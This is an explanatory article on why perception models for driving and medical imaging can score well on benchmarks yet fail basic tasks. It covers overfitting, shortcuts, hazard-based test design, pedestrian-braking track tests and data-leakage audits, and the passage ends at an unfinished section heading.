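# Perception Models That Score Well but Fail Basic Tasks: How to Diagnose Them and Whether to Trust Them in Safety-Critical Use

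## What overfitting and weakness on basic tasks mean in a perception model

A perception model is a trained computer model that turns sensor input, like camera images, X-rays or lidar (distance readings from laser pulses), into statements about what is there, such as a pedestrian ahead on the left or a shadow on the lung. Driver-assistance systems use perception models for collision warnings and lane keeping, and surgical robots use them to identify organs and track instruments. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls machine learning already indispensable to the car industry. A related type, the end-to-end driving model, goes straight from sensor input to a driving plan, without separate parts for perception and planning. Another, the vision-language model, takes an image and a question in ordinary words and answers in words.

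A perception model can score near the top of a benchmark (a standard public test) and still fail at a basic task, one that a competent person does without effort and the application relies on, such as noticing that the road is blocked. Engineers tend to explain this by calling the model "overfitted" or "weak on the basics". These are separate findings, and a test for one can miss the other entirely, but engineers often use the terms interchangeably.

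Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle across its campus and has a camera-based pedestrian detector for it. (The shuttle is hypothetical, and so are its numbers.)

### How a model gets its score

To build the detector, engineers collect images and pay people to draw a box around every pedestrian. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds in an image, computes one number for the mismatch between the model's boxes and the ones people drew, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that number. It repeats this for the whole collection of images many times. Nobody specifies what a pedestrian looks like, so the model can learn any pixel pattern that brings its boxes closer to the ones people drew.

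Before training starts, the engineers set aside a random part of the collection, called the held-out test set, and score the finished model on it. The shuttle's test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, and the detector misses 150 of them. Its miss rate, the share of objects present that the model fails to report, is 1.5%, which does not count false alarms.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the statistical argument for trusting a test score. For a model *f* and a source of examples *D*, testers want to know *L_D(f)*, the probability that *f* errs on a new example from *D*. They can't observe this directly, so they compute *L_S(f)*, the share of errors *f* makes on a sample *S*. If *S* is drawn at random from *D* and wasn't used to build *f*, the two values differ only by chance. With 10,000 examples, they differ by no more than about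 one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a contract that covers the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. It does not cover performance on any particular kind of case or on data from other distributions. The argument depends on the random split, which also limits it. If every campus photograph came from one camera, at one height, in one dry autumn, then so did every test photograph. A detector whose output depends on a quirk of that camera scores well because the test photographs share the quirk.

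### Three kinds of overfitting

Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the available data, so that the score overstates performance on other data. The peculiarities can belong to the training examples, to a test set that a team has used too often, or to a single source that supplied all the data. Using the same word for all three causes confusion because their symptoms and remedies differ.

Overfitting to the training examples is the textbook case. If the shuttle detector missed 0.1% of the pedestrians in its training images and 9% of those in the test set, it would have learned details of individual training images that do not carry over to new ones. The gap between training and test scores is a symptom of this kind of overfitting only.

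A near-perfect training score does not by itself prove that a model has a problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits a well-known experiment in which researchers trained image networks on random labels. The networks fitted those labels almost perfectly but did badly on test data. When trained on the true labels, the same networks again fitted their training data closely, and they also did well on test data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) separates three outcomes of a perfect fit: benign, where the model is still right almost everywhere; tempered, where the fit causes a clear but limited loss of accuracy; and catastrophic, where the model is wrong everywhere except on the training points. A tester needs the test score to tell these outcomes apart, because the training score is perfect in all three.

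A team can overfit to a reused test set through ordinary work. It trains a version, checks the test score, changes something, checks again, and keeps what did best. After enough rounds, the test set has become part of the training process. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) cites the known worst case for yes-or-no predictions, in which *k* scored attempts, each informed by earlier scores, on *n* test cases can inflate the test score in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). For 100 attempts on 10,000 cases, that is about 0.1, or ten percentage points, give or take a constant factor.

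In a particle-physics contest on the competition site Kaggle, with close to 2,000 participants, one team was first in the public ranking but fell to eighth when the organisers scored everyone on data they had kept back. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had said that it adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

But the worst case seems to be rare in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting from reuse. Recht and colleagues came to a similar view by a more laborious route. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had been tuning against for almost a decade. They went back to the same photo site, looked for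 similar upload dates and gave paid labellers the same instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. To find out why, they split the difference in error between the old test set *S* and the new one *S′* into three parts:

*L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)*

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set. The second is the difference between the old source and the new one, *D′*. The third is random sampling variation, which at 10,000 images is far too small to explain a drop of eleven points. If tuning were the cause, the later models should have lost the most, since they followed more years of it, but they lost less than the older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. That leaves the second bracket. The new photographs were slightly harder despite the researchers' care, and when the researchers kept only the easiest candidates,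 the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test set.

This is less reassuring for the shuttle, because ImageNet and the Kaggle contests had large test sets. A team that keeps checking its detector against the same 100 pedestrians on rainy nights has *n* = 100, and by the same formula 25 rounds of adjustment could, in the worst case, make the score on those pedestrians meaningless. Comparing the training and test scores won't reveal the problem, since both look good, so the team can detect it only by testing on fresh examples.

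Overfitting to one data source is the kind of overfitting that matters most for safety and is hardest to see from inside a project. Every image collection has a signature that can identify it. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. It was right on 84.7% of held-out images, where guessing would give 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while twenty human experts averaged 45.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute what the network had learned. They attribute much of the signature to traces of the images' original resolution that survive resizing, and when they grouped images by content alone, the collections became nearly indistinguishable. Their explanation is, if anything, more worrying for someone judging a safety case, because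 a person looking through the test images would notice if every pedestrian wore a red coat but would not notice resizing artefacts.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show how a test set from the same source as the training data hides overfitting. They planted a link between category and file compression in ImageNet's training photographs by assigning each category one of 22 compression settings. They varied how often a picture received its category's setting instead of a random one, and trained a separate model at each level. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same planted link but fell on the original test pictures. A team with only the first test set would have seen scores improve while its models got worse at recognising objects.

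The remedy is external validation, or testing on data that other people collected in other places or with other equipment. The National Academies note that models trained on one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another, and that classifiers for pneumonia and retinal disease do poorly on data from different hospitals or devices.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses nested sets of rules to explain why a model may fit the camera or the file format even when the pedestrian is visible in the picture. Of all the rules that could map images to labels, some get the training data right. Some of those also get a test set from the same source right, and only some of those keep working on data that differs systematically. A rule that passes the training data but fails the same-source test is overfit in the textbook sense.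 A rule that passes both but fails on systematically different data uses a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about.

In a toy example, researchers trained a network to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to sort by position. It could also have sorted the training pictures by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit the training data equally well, so a tester can't find out which one the network uses by testing it on more pictures from the same source.

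Real cases follow the same pattern. One classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, identifying the hospital was enough for a decent score. The pneumonia model was both using a shortcut and overfitting to a data source. The two ideas overlap a lot, though Geirhos and colleagues reserve "overfitting" for the textbook kind.

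Larger models still rely on misleading associations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 such associations and found that even the best models often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models handle associations they had not seen before, but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

A shortcut does harm when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites a distinction between two kinds. In a diversity shift, inputs come from a region the training data never covered, as in the shuttle's first snowfall. In a correlation shift, familiar features appear in new combinations. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images stood on pale pavement, the detector could have come to depend on the pavement, and could then miss someone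 stepping out between parked cars on dark asphalt.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues show that models trained on the same data, with the same misleading cues available as shortcuts, can still have different flaws. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Which model a team gets may depend on something as trivial as the random seed, the number that sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples.

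In their main vision experiment, they trained the same network, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the 50 copies had nearly identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which deliberately change the input or the scene to see whether performance holds. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as high. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set did not predict how well it would do on the stress tests. The accuracy of a larger model, pre-trained on a far bigger image collection, also varied much more on some of the corrupted images than on clean ones.

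They found a similar pattern in a model meant for clinics, which detects diabetic eye disease. They compared ten copies that again differed only in a random starting point. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two copies made predictions that were nearly equally reliable on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the unfamiliar fifth.

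If the shuttle's supplier retrains the detector with the same data and code, the new version may perform differently in rain even if it again misses 1.5% on the test set. Evidence about conditions outside the test set therefore applies only to the trained model that produced it, and each new version needs new tests in those conditions before approval.

### Weak on a basic task is a different finding

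An overfitted perception model has a higher score than its performance elsewhere justifies, whereas a model that is weak on a basic task has trouble with a basic ability. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article by three of the shortcut researchers, recommends this distinction between performing well on a dataset and acquiring an ability.

A model can be overfitted without being weak on basic tasks. For example, if an image classifier scores ten points lower on a rebuilt test because it confuses similar dog breeds, its original score was inflated, but those mistakes would not matter to a shuttle operator.

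A model can also score well on common benchmarks and still fail basic visual tasks. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, asked nine vision-language models to count black dots on a white background, and measured how many dots each could handle before it gave the exact number less than 80% of the time. The limit was 3 dots for one model and about 150 for the two best. On photographs of two to ten objects, the models gave the exact number between 59% and 92% of the time. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, set tasks such as following a rope through its crossings or counting patches that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 items, though such models are close to the ceiling on common image benchmarks. Letting models write and run their own image-analysis code raised the scores to between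 25% and 51%. The test is small, and its designers chose tasks that can't be solved in a single look. The common benchmarks may still be accurate about what they measure, but they mostly don't include tasks like these.

Overfitting and weakness on a basic task sometimes have the same cause. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to count stones in pictures of Go boards with at most 49 stones. It was always right up to 49 stones and almost always wrong from 50 on, although it could count characters in a line of text up to 99. On a test set from the same source as the training pictures, it would have scored 100%. That score would be overfitted to the source, and the model would lack the basic ability to count what is in a picture, both because the training pictures stopped at 49 stones. Testers need to test a basic ability directly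 rather than look for a gap between two scores, because a model that lacks the ability may fail at the task everywhere and show no gap.

### What there is to trust

The university can decide whether to trust this detector only after specifying the task (detecting a person in the shuttle's path early enough to stop), the conditions, the failure rate the operator will accept, and the backup for when the detector fails. The conditions make up the operating domain, the stated places, weather, light, speeds and users for which a system is meant to work. The backup might be a safety driver, a second sensor, or a runtime monitor, which checks the system during use and signals when not to rely on its perception.

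The failure rate needs care too. Missing a pedestrian in one photograph is not yet hitting one, since the shuttle may get a better view a moment later, or may have steered itself into a worse one. To learn about that, testers need a closed-loop test, in which the model's own outputs determine what it sees next. A miss rate on recorded images comes earlier and is much cheaper, and it already holds more information than the single figure of 1.5% lets on. The way to get at it is to divide the test set into slices, subsets of cases that share a property:

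| Slice | Pedestrians in test | Missed | Miss rate | Share of test | Share on the planned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 95 | 1.0% | 95% | 50% |
| Dry night | 400 | 35 | 8.75% | 4% | 35% |
| Rainy night | 100 | 20 | 20% | 1% | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |

The 1.5% is an average over a test set that is almost all daylight. The planned route runs into the evening through a wet winter, so only half of the pedestrians it meets will be in daylight. To get the figure for the route, weight each slice by its share in use:

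*expected miss rate = sum over slices of (share in use × miss rate in the slice)*

For the shuttle, that gives 0.50 × 1.0% + 0.35 × 8.75% + 0.15 × 20% = 0.5% + 3.06% + 3.0%, or a miss rate of about 6.6%. The same detector misses more than four times as many pedestrians as the headline figure implies. Rainy nights account for 15% of the pedestrians but nearly half of the misses. The shares have to be based on pedestrians rather than hours of driving, which is easy to get wrong if the campus empties after dark.

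The formula corrects only for the mix of conditions. It assumes that rainy nights on the route resemble those in the test set, an assumption that a shortcut or overfitting to a data source would undermine. The 20% figure is also based on only 100 pedestrians, so the true rate could be well above or below it. The table has no rows for snow or fog, and if the shares omit them too, the formula will still give a result, but one that doesn't account for those conditions.

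## Listing the basic tasks and conditions the model must handle

The shuttle team's table had no rows for snow or fog because the team made it by dividing up the images it already had. Any list of tests that starts from the available data will have gaps like this. It is safer to start from what could hurt someone, work out what the model must see to prevent it, and write down the tests and their pass marks before anyone looks at a score. A team that already knows its detector misses 20% of pedestrians on rainy nights has a motive to treat rain as an exceptional case, or to set the pass mark at a 25% miss rate.

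### From hazards to tests

The car industry has a standard for this kind of analysis, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022). It covers harm that a vehicle causes when nothing in it is broken, such as when a working camera's software doesn't recognise a wheelchair. Faults such as a cracked camera lens fall under a different standard.

In the standard, the chain leading to harm starts with a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or technical capability. The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in the scene, activates it. If the weakness is in one component, such as the pedestrian detector, that component then produces a wrong or inadequate output, called an output insufficiency. This can contribute, alone or together with other components' errors, to hazardous behaviour by the whole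 vehicle. For example, the shuttle's detector might be poor at separating dark clothing from dark asphalt (functional insufficiency). Someone in a black coat crosses an unlit stretch of road (triggering condition), the detector draws no box around them (output insufficiency), and the shuttle does not brake (hazardous behaviour).

These distinctions affect what a team tests. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, apply the chain to neural networks at the car supplier Bosch and point out that very different triggers can lead to the same wrong output. A network may miss a stop sign because someone has stuck a confusing patch on it, or because the sign's design was missing from the training data. Each cause needs its own test and remedy. Some wrong outputs are not dangerous. The car still stops if the network mistakes an unfamiliar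 sign for another one that also requires stopping.

Weaknesses in the specification are the hardest to find by testing the model. If nobody wrote down that the shuttle must detect people in wheelchairs, a detector that misses them still meets its specification and will pass a test suite built from it.

So the test writer goes through the chain backwards, from the hazard to the output that would cause it and then to the conditions that could trigger that output. The shuttle's worst hazard is hitting someone who is crossing. Suppose it travels at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), takes half a second to start braking, and slows at 2 m/s², gently enough for standing passengers. Then:

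*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)* = 2.8 + 7.7 = 10.5 metres

The model must detect a person in the shuttle's path from at least 12 metres away, which includes a small safety margin. A detector that first finds the person at 8 metres would score a hit in an ordinary image test, but the shuttle would not stop in time.

Each task also needs a matching negative case, a similar scene in which the right response is to do nothing. Without one, a detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame passes everything. False alarms cause harm too. ISO illustrates a triggering condition with an emergency braking system that takes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a motorway. On the shuttle, a needless hard stop could throw a standing passenger to the floor. The first entries in the list might look like this:

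| Hazard | Basic task | Conditions | Pass threshold | Matching negative case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle hits someone crossing | Detect a person in the path from at least 12 m | All light, weather, pedestrians and clothing in the operating domain | Misses at most 1 in 1,000 | Person standing on the pavement: brakes for at most 1 in 200 |
| Shuttle drives into a closed road | Recognise from at least 12 m that the way is blocked | Barrier, parked van or fallen branch, by day and night | Misses at most 1 in 1,000 | Barrier swung open beside the road: brakes for at most 1 in 200 |
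| Shuttle pulls away into someone at a stop | Detect a person within 2 m of the front | Standing, crouching or partly hidden | Misses at most 1 in 10,000 | Passenger waiting behind the line: fails to pull away at most 1 time in 50 |

The team has to set the thresholds independently of the model's current performance. In the standard, they start from a tolerable level of risk, called the acceptance criterion, which a company might base on accident statistics. Suppose the university accepts one failure to brake for every 10,000 people in the shuttle's path and expects the safety driver to catch nine misses in ten. The detector may then miss 1 person in 1,000. That calculation optimistically assumes the driver is still alert after months of uneventful trips, so a cautious team would assume the driver catches fewer misses and set a stricter threshold.

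The same steps work for a model that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. One hazard is that a patient with a collapsed lung waits for hours. The basic task is to flag the collapsed lung, and the conditions include portable scanners and patients who are lying down. A good negative case is a fold of skin whose edge looks like the edge of a collapsed lung.

### Writing a test that a person would pass

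A failed test is evidence of a weak model only if the test is sound. If the question is vague, or if people can't see the answer in the image either, the failure may have nothing to do with the model's basic abilities. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rule out many such questions. This benchmark for vision-language models has 2,876 short-answer questions about images, in 21 groups such as counting, tracing a line and reading characters, and every question had to pass five checks.

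The first gate requires the question to be clear. In early trials, many apparent perception failures came from ambiguous questions, such as ones that didn't specify whether to count an object cut in half by the edge of the picture. The researchers listed the common ambiguities and rewrote questions until independent annotators read them the same way. Next, the question must have exactly one correct answer, and the image alone must justify it. For these two gates, reviewers recorded which parts of the picture support the answer.

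The fourth gate checks whether people can answer the question. Three ordinary adults, who had not seen any model's answers, each had 60 seconds to answer it alone. They could zoom in but not enhance the image. A question passed only if all three gave the verified answer and none flagged a problem. The last gate removes questions that someone could answer from the text without seeing the image.

The researchers then tested eight models. Overall scores ranged from 24.0% to 65.6%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. Counting was the weakest of the 21 groups, and the best score on its 131 items was GPT-6 Astra's 27.5%. The same model scored 83.4% on telling apart things that look nearly alike, so the overall score is a poor guide to any one ability. In one image, a comic-style bubble contains the misspelt word "cirto". Four leading models each answered three times, and all twelve answers were "grito",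 Spanish for "shout". The models gave the expected word instead of the one shown, which would be worrying in a system that has to read temporary road signs.

A shuttle team could copy the gates almost unchanged, with one exception. Su and colleagues discard an item if people can't find the answer in the image. A safety team should drop such items from the model's test but keep them in the list of hazards. If three people can't see a pedestrian in a foggy camera image, better training won't reliably fix the problem, and the shuttle needs another sensor or must stay in the depot in fog.

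The scores need more careful interpretation than the gates. After the gates, the researchers removed saturated items, which models already answered too easily for the results to be informative. They don't give the number removed, the cut-off or the models used for screening. Removing saturated items keeps a benchmark useful for comparing models, but the score is then not a failure rate in everyday use. If a model fails 50 of 1,000 everyday tasks and the test's designers remove 900 of the tasks it passes, its failure rate rises from 5% to 50% without any change in the model. A deployment test should keep its easy items, because a retrained version of the model may start to fail them.

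One published counting item asks how many rings in a picture match a marked one. The answer is 106, which is hard to reconcile with a 60-second limit and a rule against extensive counting. The low counting scores are good evidence that models count badly in crowded pictures, but weak evidence about whether a model can count three people at a crossing.

The scoring rule errs in the opposite direction. Each model answered every question three times and passed if at least one answer was correct, a measure known as pass@3. The best model passed 65.6% of the items, so its average accuracy on a single try could be anywhere from 21.9%, if it answered each passed item correctly only once, to 65.6%, if it did so all three times. This rule is much too lenient for judging safety. A detector with a 70% chance of seeing a pedestrian on each independent try succeeds at least once in three tries 97.3% of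 the time, but succeeds on all three only 34.3% of the time. A detector on a moving shuttle gets several tries at the same person, but they are not independent. If a black coat hides someone in one frame, it will probably hide them in the next. A detection in the last frame also comes too late.

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores much more strictly. The researchers asked 25 models to describe 1,038 crowded images and checked each description against a list of facts, on average about four essential ones and six finer details. A description that misses even one essential fact scores zero. The best model scored 70.07%. A safety test should score the same way, because describing the trees, the kerb and the parked cars correctly does not make up for missing a child. The choice of images is less suitable for a safety test. Three leading models wrote and revised the reference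 descriptions, people checked the result, and the researchers discarded any image on which the models could not agree. That probably removed some of the images that models find hardest.

### A basic test on a track

To find out whether a vehicle brakes, testers put a dummy on a track, because questions about still images can't show this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, runs such tests for its car ratings. Its *Front crash prevention* gives good examples of tasks written with their conditions. In one, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight while the car is travelling at 12 or 25 mph. In another, an adult walks across the road in the dark, with the car travelling at the same speeds.

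The dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested what happens when the clothes change. They drove three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. The dummy crossed from the near or the far side of the road. It wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The moving pattern of such strips helps human drivers recognise a person. Light towers gave the crosswalk 0, 10 or 20 lux, and US federal guidance recommends 20. That made 24 conditions with low beams, and the researchers added two with high beams and black clothing. They ran each condition up to three times, stopping after two runs if both gave the same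 clear result.

The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. These are the results with low beams, where anything under 100% means that the car hit the dummy at least once:

| Clothing | CR-V at 0 / 10 / 20 lux | CX-5 at 0 / 10 / 20 lux | Forester at 0 / 10 / 20 lux |
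|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 / 9 / 39% | 30 / 31 / 84% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| White | 0 / 95 / 62% | 38 / 33 / 32% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0 / 0 / 0% | 53 / 58 / 62% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 82 / 100% |

With the strips, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed in any lighting. Yet the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, one step below the Forester's "superior", in the institute's night-time test with the standard dummy. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for test dummies may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly for them, which would be a form of overfitting to a test set.

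In the standard's terms, the strips are the triggering condition and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. The functional insufficiency is still unknown. The researchers suspect that the systems detected separate bright fragments instead of a human form, but a test of the whole car can't show whether the cause was a weak perception model, an inadequate camera or a cautious braking rule.

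The study has other limits. It tested three cars, with at most six runs behind each low-beam figure, so a difference like that between the CR-V's 95% and 62% in white clothing may be due to chance. The strips were on black cloth, but road workers usually wear them on fluorescent orange or yellow. The dummy also walked into the car's path in every run, so a system that braked at every crosswalk, even an empty one, would have matched the Forester's near-perfect record. A track test therefore also needs runs in which the car should not brake.

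The motoring association AAA filled one of these gaps by dressing its dummy in real high-visibility workwear, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports five runs per condition with each of four newer cars. By day, the workwear did not worsen the results. At night, a Honda Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs in ordinary clothes and in none in workwear. With workwear, a Chevrolet Malibu improved from one of five to three, and a Tesla Model 3 from four to five. A Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in both outfits. Five runs are too few to rule out chance in any single comparison. Still, the Accord gave no warning in any of its night-time workwear runs, though it stopped for the same outfit in all five daytime runs, so testing the workwear only by day would have missed this failure.

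### Combining the conditions

The Accord's results show why a list of separate conditions is not enough, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Suppose the shuttle team chooses 6 light levels, 5 weather types, 4 kinds of pedestrian (adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle), 5 kinds of clothing and 3 distances. That gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,800 combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing each once would take 300 hours on the track, and the team could do some of the runs only when it snowed.

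Software testers shorten such lists with a standard method called pairwise coverage. They choose tests so that every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor. The shuttle's five factors give 209 pairs of values, and each test covers ten of them. At least 30 tests are needed, because there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of light and weather values and each test can include only one. For the shuttle, 30 well-chosen tests are also enough.

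The case for testing conditions only in pairs comes from records of software failures. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two factors cause most failures and that nearly all involve no more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40% of one web server's failures, a pair of values caused another 30%, and almost 90% involved three values or fewer. Pairwise tests could therefore have missed about 30% of that server's failures. NIST describes the evidence, which comes from six studies, as not conclusive.

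The track results partly fit this pattern. The CR-V and the CX-5 failed with reflective strips at every light level, so any test that included the strips would have exposed the problem. Exposing the CR-V's failure to slow for white clothing also required an unlit crosswalk, because the car slowed sharply when the crosswalk had some light.

But pairwise coverage can miss most combinations of three factors. There are 150 combinations of light, weather and clothing, and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them. If the detector fails only when an unlit road, heavy rain and a black coat occur together, there is an 80% chance that the set doesn't include that combination. Covering every combination of three factors would take at least 150 tests. The method also gives a child in the dark at 12 metres no more weight than an adult at noon at 30 metres, so the team should add the most dangerous combinations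 from its hazard analysis by hand.

Perception failures are often intermittent, which also undermines the method. If a file name of a certain length crashes a web server, it will usually do so every time, so one test is enough. But at night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, AAA's Accord failed to detect it at all in two runs, braked too late in one and avoided it in two. A single run could have given any of these results. Thirty single runs can uncover a gross failure like the one with the strips, but they can't show that a detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

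Combining listed values cannot produce a value that nobody listed. A team that copied the standard dummy's black shirt and blue trousers could have tested every combination on its list without learning anything about reflective strips. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a complete list is impossible, because a road scene can always be described in finer detail, down to textures and individual pixels. They suggest using the operating domain to plan what to record, then recording in many real situations instead of relying on test tracks or synthetic images, so that details nobody thought to specify get into the data by chance.

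## Checking whether the test score measures perception at all

Recording many real situations gives a better test set, but a good score on it can still have little to do with perception. The model may have seen the test scenes, or very similar ones, during training, or it may reach the right answers without using the object in question. A team can check for the first problem by auditing the data, and for the second by auditing the input, which means removing parts of the picture and seeing whether the answers change. Both audits are cheap compared with track tests, so they should come first.

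### Copies of test images in the training data

Suppose the shuttle's images are video frames recorded at ten a second, and one pedestrian stays in view for four seconds. That gives 40 nearly identical pictures. If the team sends a random fifth of all frames to the test set, about 8 of the 40 will go there and 32 will stay in training. The statistical argument for trusting a test score assumes independent examples, which these are not. The team can fix this by assigning each recording entirely to training or entirely to testing.

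Comparing a fingerprint of each file's bytes finds exact copies but misses an image that someone has resized or saved again. The usual next step is a perceptual hash, a short code for an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. Similar images get similar codes. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tried one on public collections of brain-tumour MRI scans. As a control, they also ran it on a collection of chest X-rays in which other checks had found no duplicates. The hash flagged 93% of the control's test images as duplicates, because all chest X-rays look alike in outline.

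For a stricter comparison, they shrank every image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, removed differences in brightness and contrast, and computed the correlation between each test image and every training image. Identical pictures have a correlation of 1. They counted any pair at 0.98 or above as duplicates and found that 460 of the 1,600 test images in the most widely used collection, or 28.8%, had a duplicate in the training set. Raising the threshold to 0.995 still left 432, so the result hardly depends on the cut-off. Any team that runs a duplicate search needs the same control to tell duplicates from pictures of the same kind of thing.

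Even careful searches for test images that are duplicated in the training data can produce different counts. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) describes a search of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two widely used collections of tiny photographs, in which a network proposed similar pairs and people checked them. The search found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had near-duplicates in the training set. Recht and colleagues had estimated the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%.

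Removing duplicates affects some scores much more than others. When Vangala and colleagues dropped the 460 leaked images, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) changed by less than one percentage point on average. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports a much larger effect for models that recognise malicious software from pictures of its code. On the four datasets with substantial leakage, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points after deduplication. To check whether the smaller training set had caused the drop, the researchers held the test set fixed and put duplicates back into training, but accuracy did not recover. Deduplicating therefore seems to do little harm to model quality, though it does leave a smaller test set. The brain-tumour set would shrink from 1,600 images to 1,140.

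Even if the score stays stable after deduplication, the training and test sets may still contain images from the same patients. Vangala and colleagues traced many of the brain scans to an original release with patient identifiers, which contained 3,064 images from 233 people. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who also had images in the training set.

### The same patient on both sides

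An MRI scan is a stack of slices, and two slices of one head are different images of the same tumour, so a duplicate search won't remove them. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) measured how much slices from the same patient add to a score. They used the 3,064 original slices and found no exact duplicates among them. They divided the slices into five groups and trained each model five times, testing it each time on the group left out. In one arrangement, they kept all of a patient's slices in the same group. In the other, they assigned slices individually, keeping the groups' sizes and numbers of each tumour type the same.

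A standard network, ResNet50, reached a balanced accuracy of 93.9% on unfamiliar patients and 98.2% when the same patients appeared in both the training and test data. Three other networks gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points from this overlap. ResNet50's error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%, so the overlap hid about 70% of its errors. The overlap also made the model's confidence look more trustworthy, shrinking the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 3.2 points to 0.3.

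It isn't clear what the networks were picking up. In a follow-up, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices with either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour type from other people. When every eligible test patient also had slices in the training set, ResNet50 gained 5.9 points from the familiar patients in one group and 0.2 in another, and only one of five planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Slices from one patient share a scanner and a tumour position as well as the same head anatomy. Which of these cues the networks used hardly matters for predicting how the model will do on the next patient, because none of them will be there.

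The inflation can be much worse in other fields. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work on microscope slides where having tiles from the same patient in both the training and test sets raised scores by up to 41 points. It also cites a review that found none of 415 studies good enough for clinical use, with patient duplication among the most common failings.

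Splitting by patient requires patient identifiers, which are missing from the copies of the brain-tumour data that most researchers download. Splitting this way also shows how small the dataset is. Each of Li and Oluwadare's test groups has more than 500 slices but fewer than 50 patients, and the number of patients is closer to the real sample size.

### The same street on both sides

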